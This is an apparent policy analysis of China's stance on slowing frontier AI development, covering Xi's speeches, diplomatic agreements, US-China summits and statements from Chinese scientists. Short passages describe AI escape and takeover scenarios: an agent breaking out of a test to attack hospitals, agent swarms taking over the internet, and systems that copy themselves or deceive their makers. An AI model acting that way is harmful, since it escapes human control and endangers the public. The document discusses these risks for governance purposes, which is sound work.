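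Xi addressed risk second, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI "always under human control". In the next sentence he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others. Readers in both Beijing and Washington would have understood this as a reference to American restrictions. MIRI quotes the part about human control but leaves out the objection that follows.

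Xi's third and fourth recommendations were to respect different cultures and to give the UN a stronger role. He then valued the core industries of China's "smart economy" at at least 1 trillion yuan, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years.

The warning about loss of control comes near the end. In MIRI's version, Xi observes that AI is advancing at "a staggering speed" and then, after a marked cut, asks for measures to "forestall loss of control". The omitted words are about ensuring that AI develops "for the positive, for good and for humanity" and making oversight "precise and effective". In the full passage, Xi takes the speed as given and asks for oversight that can cope with it. The short version isn't false, but it could leave a reader thinking that he wanted to change the speed.

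He had made the same point at the start of the speech. In a second English version, Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), edited by the China newsletter Sinocism, he asks how governance is "to keep up" when technology challenges ethics. People who favour a slowdown see the same gap between AI and the rules for it, but would close it by holding AI back until the rules are ready. Xi used the image of a "fine steed" that gallops "with both speed and stability". Zhang had also used the image of a horse in 2023, and Xi's version adds a rider but does not call for a slower pace.

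The speech was still a change in what Chinese leaders say about AI risk. In a *Forum* of expert comments from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised loss of control as a risk of future technologies in general, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's leadership body. Outsiders see only summaries of those sessions, but he gave the Shanghai speech in public to a foreign audience.

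Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noted that Xi gave AI safety a prominent place in his remarks, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it dutifully in a list. Xi also separated "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which Arcesati thinks may be a sign that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as what people do with them.

Over three years, the warning came first from an ambassador, then from a vice premier, and then from Xi. A foreign government risks little by discounting another speech, but Chinese officials can't ignore what the top leader says, and companies also look to such speeches for guidance. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. If she is right, the speech will have led to tighter constraints on China's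 own companies. She also expects China to compete vigorously in AI, and reads the speech as a sign that Beijing isn't ready to give up open-source models despite its safety worries.

It is less clear what Xi fears. AI safety researchers worry mainly about alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Arcesati finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share that worry. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech took a wider view of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. The word "controllable", long common in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, protection from hackers or a preference for domestic technology.

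Lu's explanation for the change is less flattering. While Chinese models lagged, she says, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and concentrated on regulating applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Beijing needs to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns. She doesn't claim to know whether the shift will lead to action. Her explanation doesn't rule out sincere concern, since a country that builds powerful models also has more reason to fear them.

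### What anquan covers

Some of the uncertainty comes from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. English-speaking AI researchers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and misbehaving systems, and "security" for protection against hostile people. Near the start of his speech, Xi asked a question about algorithms that take part in decisions. In the official English translation he asks how to ensure "security", and in Sinocism's he asks how to guarantee "safety". Neither translation is wrong, but English readers could take the first as a question about hackers and the second as a question about faulty machines.

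Translation can also change word order. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives both the English and Chinese names of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Chinese name puts development before *anquan*, reversing the English order.

The Chinese order follows one of the party's standing formulas, which tells officials to "coordinate development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*). The idea is that a country needs order and protection to grow, and that growth pays for the protection. In practice the two are often compatible. For example, a company can fix a leak of user data without delaying the training of its next model.

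A slowdown is a harder case because it means giving up some development for safety, and the formula contains no rule for how much to give up. An official could cite it to support speeding up, by arguing that a backward country is never secure, or to support a halt, by arguing that no development is worth having if it ends in disaster. Beijing could therefore join a slowdown without abandoning the formula, but its frequent use of the formula is almost no evidence of whether it would.

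Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, applied the formula at length in September 2026, in an article for a magazine run by China's internet regulator. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates the line as making innovation "the primary driving force, and security as the baseline requirement". Chen put it in a passage about mobilising the whole country's resources to achieve a "systemic leap" in AI capabilities, although a security baseline could in principle be used to stop a dangerous project. He also described AI as the main arena of global technological competition.

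Most of the dangers Chen listed come from people using AI against China. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* puts political threats first, including "hostile forces" that use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds AI-assisted hacking, foreign spies who gather data with AI tools, and Chinese users who enter sensitive information into foreign AI products. Chen also mentioned AI's growing influence on the outcome of battles. China Daily's list doesn't include AI systems that their own operators can't control.

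This difference matters for a slowdown. If AI might escape everyone's control, a joint slowdown makes every country safer. But if the danger is an enemy with better AI, a country that slows down alone becomes less safe, and a joint slowdown helps only if the enemy actually slows down too. Chen's remedies suit the second danger. He wants a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, but also more research on chips and software so that China depends less on others. Like Xi, he sees that AI is developing faster than the law and asks for faster lawmaking.

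Still, Chen wants new laws to cover research and development as well as use, and such a law could delay training if it were written to do so. His emphasis also partly reflects his job as security minister, which is to look for enemies, so his list is better evidence of what his ministry worries about than of what the whole leadership does.

### The reply to Amodei

Chen's article appeared on the same weekend as Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Chen didn't mention the American calls to slow down, and The Business Times found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. A reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about Amodei's essay the following Monday.

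Amodei had predicted that a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides the chip controls, he wanted Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. A Chinese official who liked his call for a cooperative slowdown would still have had to object to these restrictions.

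Events in the days around the essay made a friendly answer less likely. The FBI and two other US agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. On the Sunday, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". By the time the Foreign Ministry spoke, the only slowdown on offer was one that an American company executive had proposed and Trump had rejected.

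The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said at his regular press conference on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, which served no one's interest. According to Xinhua, he also said that AI matters to the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should jointly promote its "open and inclusive development". Xinhua's report mentioned the American calls for a slowdown that had prompted the question, but Guo's reported answer doesn't contain the words "slow", "pause" or "pace".

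Guo neither accepted nor refused a slowdown. He rejected a tone and a kind of rivalry. His phrase "vicious competition" is close to what Ding had called reckless competition at Davos, and many Americans who want a slowdown would make the same complaint. Guo's call for more development is only weak evidence that he opposes a slowdown, because Chinese officials say this about AI on nearly every occasion.

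Some headlines made Guo, or his government, sound more definite. In Stan's headline, "Beijing" calls the slowdown plan a Cold War script, but that phrase comes from the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to the party's main newspaper, not from Guo. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) is more accurate because it identifies the curbs on China as the cause of the anger. It still goes slightly beyond Guo's reported words, which don't mention chips or export controls.

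The Global Times was far more specific in an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A Global Times news story the next day attributed Amodei's position to commercial interests and quoted an expert who called such talk "hostile" and "groundless".

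La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) describes the editorial's main objection, which concerned the order of events. The newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI first, so as to widen the gap, and to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing afterwards. It named three tools for the strangling:

- a ban on selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them
- a campaign against distillation
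- tighter security at American AI companies, to stop the theft of model weights, the internal numbers that hold what a model has learned

The third complaint is strange, because better protection against theft doesn't hurt a company that wasn't planning to steal, and it would also help keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The complaint about the order of steps is more reasonable. McGuire's "maximum pressure" follows the same order, and a Chinese government willing to slow down alongside the United States would have good reason to refuse to be weakened first. A government that never meant to slow down would have good reason to refuse too, so the editorial doesn't help much in determining whether China is willing.

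The Global Times also treated loss of control of AI as a real danger, arguing that excluding China would "significantly increase" the risk worldwide. The newspaper did not explain how including China would reduce the risk, and the argument is convenient for a country that wants chips. But if the Chinese government planned to dismiss the risk as American hysteria, it probably would not want its best-known tabloid to make this argument.

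*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, an opinion article in Singapore's The Straits Times, sums up a common reading of the episode. There is strong evidence that China is unwilling to address AI risks on US terms. It is ready to address them if "address" means monitor, test and regulate, but that readiness is not a promise to slow down, whether on another country's terms or its own.

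### A price that nobody has named

Chinese officials have not publicly said what they would give up for safety. They could, for example, offer to keep models below a certain size if the United States did the same. Such an offer would not bind China, but it would be informative, because a government that didn't want a limit would hesitate to propose one when the United States might accept.

Beijing's silence so far is weak evidence that it is unwilling, since governments seldom publish their concessions before a negotiation. Suppose, for illustration, that a willing government would have made such an offer in public by now 20% of the time, and an unwilling one 2% of the time. An observer who initially thought there was a 30% chance that Beijing was willing should lower that to about 26% if there has been no offer, and raise it to about 81% if there has been one.

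The second figure depends on the risk that the other side accepts the offer. That risk was small in September 2026 because Trump publicly opposed any slowdown. Whether or not it was sincere, Beijing could have proposed a joint limit, let Washington refuse and gained credit abroad. Such an offer would therefore be weaker evidence than 81% suggests. It is a little surprising that Beijing didn't make one. Perhaps it feared that a later American government would hold it to the proposal, or perhaps a call for limits would have undercut its message to developing countries that AI is an opportunity they should all be free to seize.

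## What China has agreed to with other governments

No public agreement on AI between China and other governments requires China to slow development, lets outsiders inspect a Chinese laboratory, or sets a penalty for a broken promise. The United States has accepted no such duties in these texts either, so their absence isn't a sign of Chinese obstruction. The agreements are more informative as a record of which texts China has chosen to sign and which it hasn't. China's accounts of its meetings with Washington also differ in places from the American ones.

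| Text or meeting | China's part | Legal force | Closest it comes to limiting development | How anyone could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Political declaration | Frontier developers should test their models | No procedure |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Political declaration | Governments would define when a model's risks are too severe | No procedure |
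| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Political declaration | No limit | No procedure |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Political declaration | No limit | No procedure |
| Two UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | Co-sponsored one, drafted the other | Recommendations | States should not use systems that can't respect human rights | No procedure |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, from 2025 | Joined the consensus | Creates forums, not duties for developers | Experts report on risks | Panel reports are public, but nobody inspects |
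| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 outline | Proposed it | Proposal | Members would coordinate rules and standards | Would depend on its charter |
| Military AI summits, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Endorsed the 2023 text only | Political declarations | No limit on training; they concern military use | No procedure |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Took part | No agreed text | No limit | Nothing to check |
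| Biden-Xi nuclear statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Leaders' statement | No limit on training; it concerns nuclear decisions | Very hard, because command systems are secret |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Hosted | No AI text in either readout | No limit | Nothing to check |
| SI Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Summit understanding | Exchange of views on risk | Outsiders can see whether officials meet, but not what each side withholds |
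| Military AI understanding, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Unwritten | No limit on training; it concerns military decisions | Very hard, for the same reason as nuclear decisions |

### The AI summits

Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite objections from some British politicians. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which is still one of the strongest statements of concern that China has joined. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", partly through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

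China signed a joint declaration that warned about alignment almost three years before Xi spoke in Shanghai about loss of control. Governments read such declarations closely before they sign, so this is somewhat better evidence of concern than an ambassador's speech. But accepting a phrase in a British-led document takes less conviction than proposing one.

The declaration's commitments were much weaker than its warnings might suggest, and a government could honour all of them without delaying any model. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which they expected to differ with national circumstances. They also agreed that companies building frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility to test them.

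On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release. China took no part. Britain had reserved the session for like-minded countries, so China's absence isn't evidence that it objected to the tests.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning levels of ability at which a model would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps someone build a biological weapon and a model that evades human oversight. Such thresholds work much like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, and they could halt a training run if governments gave them legal force.

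China sent a delegation to that meeting but did not sign. This is the best evidence from the summits that Beijing prefers general warnings to rules that might one day stop a Chinese developer. But it is only one document, and the ministers who signed it agreed to work on thresholds without promising to obey any. Beijing may also have objected to the other signatories, since the leaders' declaration at the same summit came only from the United States and its close partners.

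In Paris in February 2025, China joined about 60 governments in signing a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement dealt largely with access to AI, its energy use and its effects on work. The British government complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Counting signatures would rank China above Britain, which started the summits, so it is a poor measure of how seriously a government takes AI safety.

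China and the United States both endorsed the final declaration of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other governments. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives. As the summits moved from safety towards development and access, their declarations became easier to sign, so a Chinese signature became weaker evidence of what Beijing thinks about dangerous models.

### The United Nations and China's own proposal

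Chinese officials usually say the UN is the right place to make rules for AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-drafted resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it.

The American resolution makes the firmer request of the two, asking states to stop using AI systems that can't operate in line with human rights law. This restraint on use is only a recommendation, because the General Assembly can't bind its members on such matters. Neither resolution covers military AI.

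In August 2025 the General Assembly created two new bodies, again without a vote. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the risks and benefits of AI without prescribing policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its founding resolution provides for a summary by the co-chairs, who can report that some governments want limits on training but can't impose any.

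China's support for the UN route might be sincere, but Beijing can ask for strong UN rules on AI without much risk of having to follow them as long as Trump opposes such rules. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. People who expect dangerous systems within a few years have a further reason for doubt, because even a successful UN negotiation among more than 190 countries would probably take longer than that.

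In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed another forum, a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. Under the outline China gave at the time, members would share the benefits of AI with poorer countries and coordinate their development strategies, rules and technical standards. It did not include inspections or limits on training.

A permanent organisation could take on such tasks later if its members agreed. Its value as evidence of China's willingness to slow down would depend on the powers in its charter. A charter that let staff examine members' largest data centres, including those in China, would be strong evidence, because a government with no interest in slowing down would be unlikely to agree to it. A secretariat that trains foreign officials would be useful to many countries, but such a government would be just as happy to host it.

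### Declarations on military AI

Governments have discussed military AI at a separate series of summits on its responsible use. China and the United States both endorsed the first text, a general "call to action" from The Hague in February 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024. It also has not joined the countries backing a separate American declaration on military AI.

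At the first two meetings, China's record on military AI resembled its record at the AI summits, in that it signed the general text but not the more specific one. But at the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States also declined to sign, and only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the declaration. China is therefore not alone in its reluctance to accept detailed rules on military AI.

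Even if China had signed all of these texts, we would learn little from them about a slowdown, because they deal with how armed forces use AI. Under some of them, for example, commanders should remain responsible for what their systems do.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, lasted a day and produced no joint text.

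The two governments' accounts of the meeting agree more than one might expect. The White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side called the exchange professional and constructive, but said it had also taken a stern position on American restrictions against Chinese AI and that it wanted the UN to be the main channel for governance. McGuire's complaint that Chinese diplomats used the meeting to talk about export controls matches China's own account. The governments differ over whether this was a diversion, because Beijing doesn't accept that access to chips is separate from safety.

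No second round followed while Biden was in office. The Chinese side was not solely to blame, since both delegations came with accusations and an American election was six months away. But the meeting suggests that Beijing wanted to discuss more than safety.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for care in developing military AI. Both governments included the statement on nuclear weapons in their accounts of the meeting, which makes it the clearest commitment on AI that the two countries have made together.

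The statement is still narrow. Neither government had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so each probably gave up something it didn't want. The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and recommendations given to the person who decides. If an AI system reports that missiles will land in nine minutes, a president still makes the decision, but bases it largely on that report. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to learn how much influence AI has there.

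The Lima statement shows that China will accept a specific restraint on AI, publicly and in the same words as the United States, if it applies equally to both countries and doesn't affect which one leads in AI. A cap on training could also apply equally, but it would affect which country leads.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The talks resumed under Trump in 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos model probably helped. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release but given selected organisations early access so that they could fix flaws in their software. Beijing now faced a foreign model that Chinese engineers couldn't examine and that might find weaknesses in Chinese banks or power grids. Washington had to expect a Chinese model with similar skills before long. McGuire estimated that China was only eight months behind, and Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so American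 security would soon depend partly on what those companies chose to release.

A dialogue could therefore give each side information it lacked. Geopolitechs framed the link between Mythos and the talks as a question in the title of its essay, and it is hard to claim much more, because the two governments had several other reasons to talk that spring, including a trade truce that both wanted to extend. The motive Mythos gave them also mostly concerned cyber defence, not the pace of AI development.

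Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. Officials discussed AI only lightly, and neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a vague phrase that Chinese officials also used.

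Chinese specialists nevertheless saw the summit as a beginning. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance wrote on 25 May that the summit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". In November, Ng also listed better communication on AI risks among the results of the year's first two summits. Most likely, the leaders agreed in Beijing to have their officials talk but did not write down what the talks were for.

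CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) is more sceptical, describing the language of strategic stability as a way for Beijing to extend the trade truce and gain time. On this reading, Beijing was also trying to head off new tariffs and export controls. AI talks would help with that whatever the diplomats said in them, because a president who wants a friendly summit has a reason to postpone new restrictions.

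### What the two governments agreed in September

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the next summit, in Washington, to prepare for it. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, described these exchanges as part of the regular trade consultations and called them "candid, in-depth and constructive". This was an unusual setting for talks about catastrophic risk. The officials who discussed AI safety were also bargaining over tariffs, which made it easier for either side to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

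Just before Xi's visit, Trump lowered expectations by posting about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." He plainly meant that he wanted no new rules, not a freeze on AI development. The Los Angeles Times took the post as a refusal to negotiate limits (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026).

If Trump was right about China, his remark would be more direct evidence on pace than anything Chinese officials had said in public. He may have known something from Bessent's talks, but he also had an obvious interest in sharing responsibility for a decision that many American AI researchers opposed. Xi was less definite in his opening remarks at the White House, speaking of a "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good". A US official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing Chinese concern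 about whether either government could contain the technology. Trump's account and the official's are compatible, because a worried government can still oppose limits, but they would lead Washington to expect very different things from a negotiation.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the summit's eight outcomes. The two governments agreed to create a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, set a date for the next exchange and promised a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has the same three elements in nearly the same words. The agreement doesn't mention a limit on development, and since officials must have negotiated the wording, the omission is unlikely to be an oversight by either side.

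Some analysts thought the two governments had little room to do more. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI important to global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said. Other analysts, in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), found no major breakthrough but thought new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum might matter as much in an AI emergency as the AI channel.

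By 28 September, China was calling the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A government preparing its public for a slowdown would be unlikely to use the headline's phrase "advancing AI", although an editor at a news agency may have chosen those two words.

### How an incident channel would work

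The United States proposed the incident channel, which Bessent described before the summit as a "notification mechanism", and China accepted it within a week. To see its purpose, suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test at a Chinese company and begins attacking American hospitals. American officials can see where the attack comes from but not whether anyone ordered it, so they might retaliate against what they take for a deliberate attack. With the channel, Beijing could call to explain that a test has gone wrong, describe how to recognise the agent and say what the company is doing to stop it.

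The September texts don't make clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Aalok Mehta of CSIS, who had predicted a hotline before the summit, told the Los Angeles Times that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. The channel won't be much help against a program that copies itself to new machines every few minutes if a diplomat must first reach a minister, who must then find an engineer.

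Trust is also a problem, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. The government receiving the message would want proof, such as technical records from the company, but a Chinese or American laboratory would be reluctant to give those to a rival government.

None of this affects how fast either country trains its next model, and a country might want such a channel more if it expected a race than if it expected a halt. Using the channel could be stronger evidence of Chinese concern than agreeing to it was. If Beijing voluntarily told Washington about a dangerous failure in a Chinese laboratory that hadn't yet harmed anyone abroad, it would reveal a weakness and invite American demands for tighter control, so a government that wanted the channel only for appearances would keep quiet.

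### Conflicting accounts of the summits

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. The next day, Bessent announced their understanding on military AI in an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC. AsiaOne reported that he described it variously as meaning that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human.

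These rules are different. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets, the last rule allows it because a human launched the operation, but the first does not because the drones are making military decisions alone. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions are left to AI, he expects commanders under pressure to rely on whatever it recommends.

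VOA reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks, carried by Global Times (2026), includes his general call for human control of AI but doesn't mention military decisions. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not published its own account as of 20 November.

Xi's words are broad enough to include weapons. Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific agreement, or the leaders may have agreed on something in private that Beijing preferred not to publish. American officials had also claimed agreements from both of the year's earlier summits that Chinese texts did not confirm. After the May meeting, the White House announced that Xi had agreed that Iran can't have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's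 *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) found that Chinese statements affirmed neither point. The accounts of the September and November meetings differ in similar ways.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence", September | Both sides agreed to use it | No such agreement in the list, which uses "AI" throughout |
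| Next exchange, September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Iran, September | It can never have a nuclear weapon | It should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
| Military AI, November | Humans must take part in decisions (Bessent, on television) | General call for human control, with no mention of the military |

Most of these differences are small, including the one over the name. Bessent himself had used "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" four days before the White House changed it. But together they are a reason to treat the Shenzhen understanding as an American claim until Beijing repeats it. China itself published the Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons in 2024, so other governments can quote it back to Beijing. They would have no Chinese text from Shenzhen to cite if Chinese forces gave AI more freedom next year.

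### Chip controls, and whether the dialogue has met

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and Xiao Qian had already warned against taking this kind of step just before a meeting. The new rules came close to a natural test of why Beijing takes part in the talks, because they gave it a strong reason to lose interest if it came only to get chips.

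Beijing did not withdraw, and its account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. CNA found no reference to AI chips in that account. In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, China's account of the AI talks included its complaint about American restrictions. The omission this time fits poorly with the view that China treats safety talks purely as a venue for such complaints.

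Beijing may be pursuing AI cooperation to head off further US export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is its best hope of doing so. By her account, Xi had good reason to be friendly in public, leave chips out of the announcement and let his officials press the issue with sympathetic members of Trump's team. Meanwhile, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Beijing's continued interest in AI cooperation is therefore at most weak evidence that it values the talks for their own sake.

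It isn't clear whether the dialogue has met since September. Both governments had promised an exchange in November, which The Korea Times interpreted as the leaders' own meeting. The Straits Times reported on 10 November that Bessent expected the leaders' meeting to "advance" the dialogue. No report of a separate session had appeared by late November. If the Shenzhen meeting was the exchange, it can't have covered AI in much depth. According to Ng, the leaders met for about an hour, and they also had trade, drugs, Taiwan and Iran to discuss. Specialists would need several days to compare how two countries test their models for the ability to design a pathogen.

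The Chinese account of Shenzhen also promised an "action plan" for the wider relationship, which could set a timetable for the dialogue or omit the dialogue entirely. Trump and Xi were due to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Reuters, in the report AsiaOne carried, expected them to settle the tariff cuts there and decide the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. The report did not list any decision on AI for the meeting.

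## What Chinese scientists and unofficial dialogues show

Some of China's best-known AI scientists have gone further than their government by signing statements with Western colleagues that call for bans on certain kinds of AI system. One of them, Zeng Yi, also signed a public call to pause the training of the largest models. These scientists cannot commit Beijing to anything, but several advise the government, so their views may show where official policy could go next.

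### The unofficial channel

The most prominent forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and, in April 2026, London. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the overview page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

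Each meeting produces a joint statement. In Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists also presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers report that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about it. Hosts usually express enthusiasm on such occasions, and no serving Chinese official has signed.

Largely the same people also meet in other forums. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao developed their narrow proposals, has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Yao, Zhang and three other Chinese experts on its steering committee, alongside Bengio and Russell. All of them took part in an individual capacity.

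The World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi spoke in July 2026, also hosted several safety meetings. The Beijing-based group Concordia AI held a forum whose speakers included Bengio and Zhou Bowen, director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the forum's main topics were open-weight models, global governance and recursive self-improvement, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.

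Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told the Shanghai-based news site Sixth Tone that he had seen more discussion in China of the risks that frontier models pose to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Sixth Tone also reported that many Chinese companies at the conference cared more about making AI cheaper to run than about building the most powerful models. That could slow frontier development a little, but for commercial reasons.

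### What the joint statements ask for

The five most important Chinese participants are Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Zhang was once president of the technology company Baidu, and Xue studies technology policy at Tsinghua.

| IDAIS meeting | Signatures among the five | Strongest request concerning development |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang and Zeng signed | Coordinated action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development" |
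| Beijing, March 2024 | All five signed | A ban on systems with certain dangerous abilities, and registration of large training runs |
| Venice, September 2024 | All five signed | States could require expert approval before further training |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu signed | Red lines that outsiders can verify, and mandatory safety evaluations |
| London, April 2026 | Yao and Zhang signed | Tests before release, and delayed release where necessary |

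None of these texts proposes a general pause, a cap on computing power or slower progress, but two would give governments ways to stop a developer.

Thirteen of the Beijing signatories to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) were Chinese. The statement says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently deceive its makers about such abilities. It also rules out systems that seek undue power or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.

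Some of these lines restrict a system's capabilities, even those it never uses. A developer would have to show convincingly that a model would not cross the lines, and if nobody knew how to show that, the model could not go ahead. The signatories wanted governments to register the largest training runs so that officials would know about them. Countries that failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

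The line on self-improvement is looser than it looks because it allows an AI to improve itself with "explicit human approval and assistance". A company whose AI does most of the research for its next model could comply by having an engineer approve each step. This exception may have seemed minor in 2024, but it now covers the kind of automated research that the American lab employees wanted to pace.

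The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), comes closest to proposing a slowdown. It asks developers to produce a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that a system is safe. For models above a warning threshold, it says states could require independent experts to approve this case "prior to further training or deployment". Under such a requirement, a developer would have to pause training until the experts approved, indefinitely if they never did.

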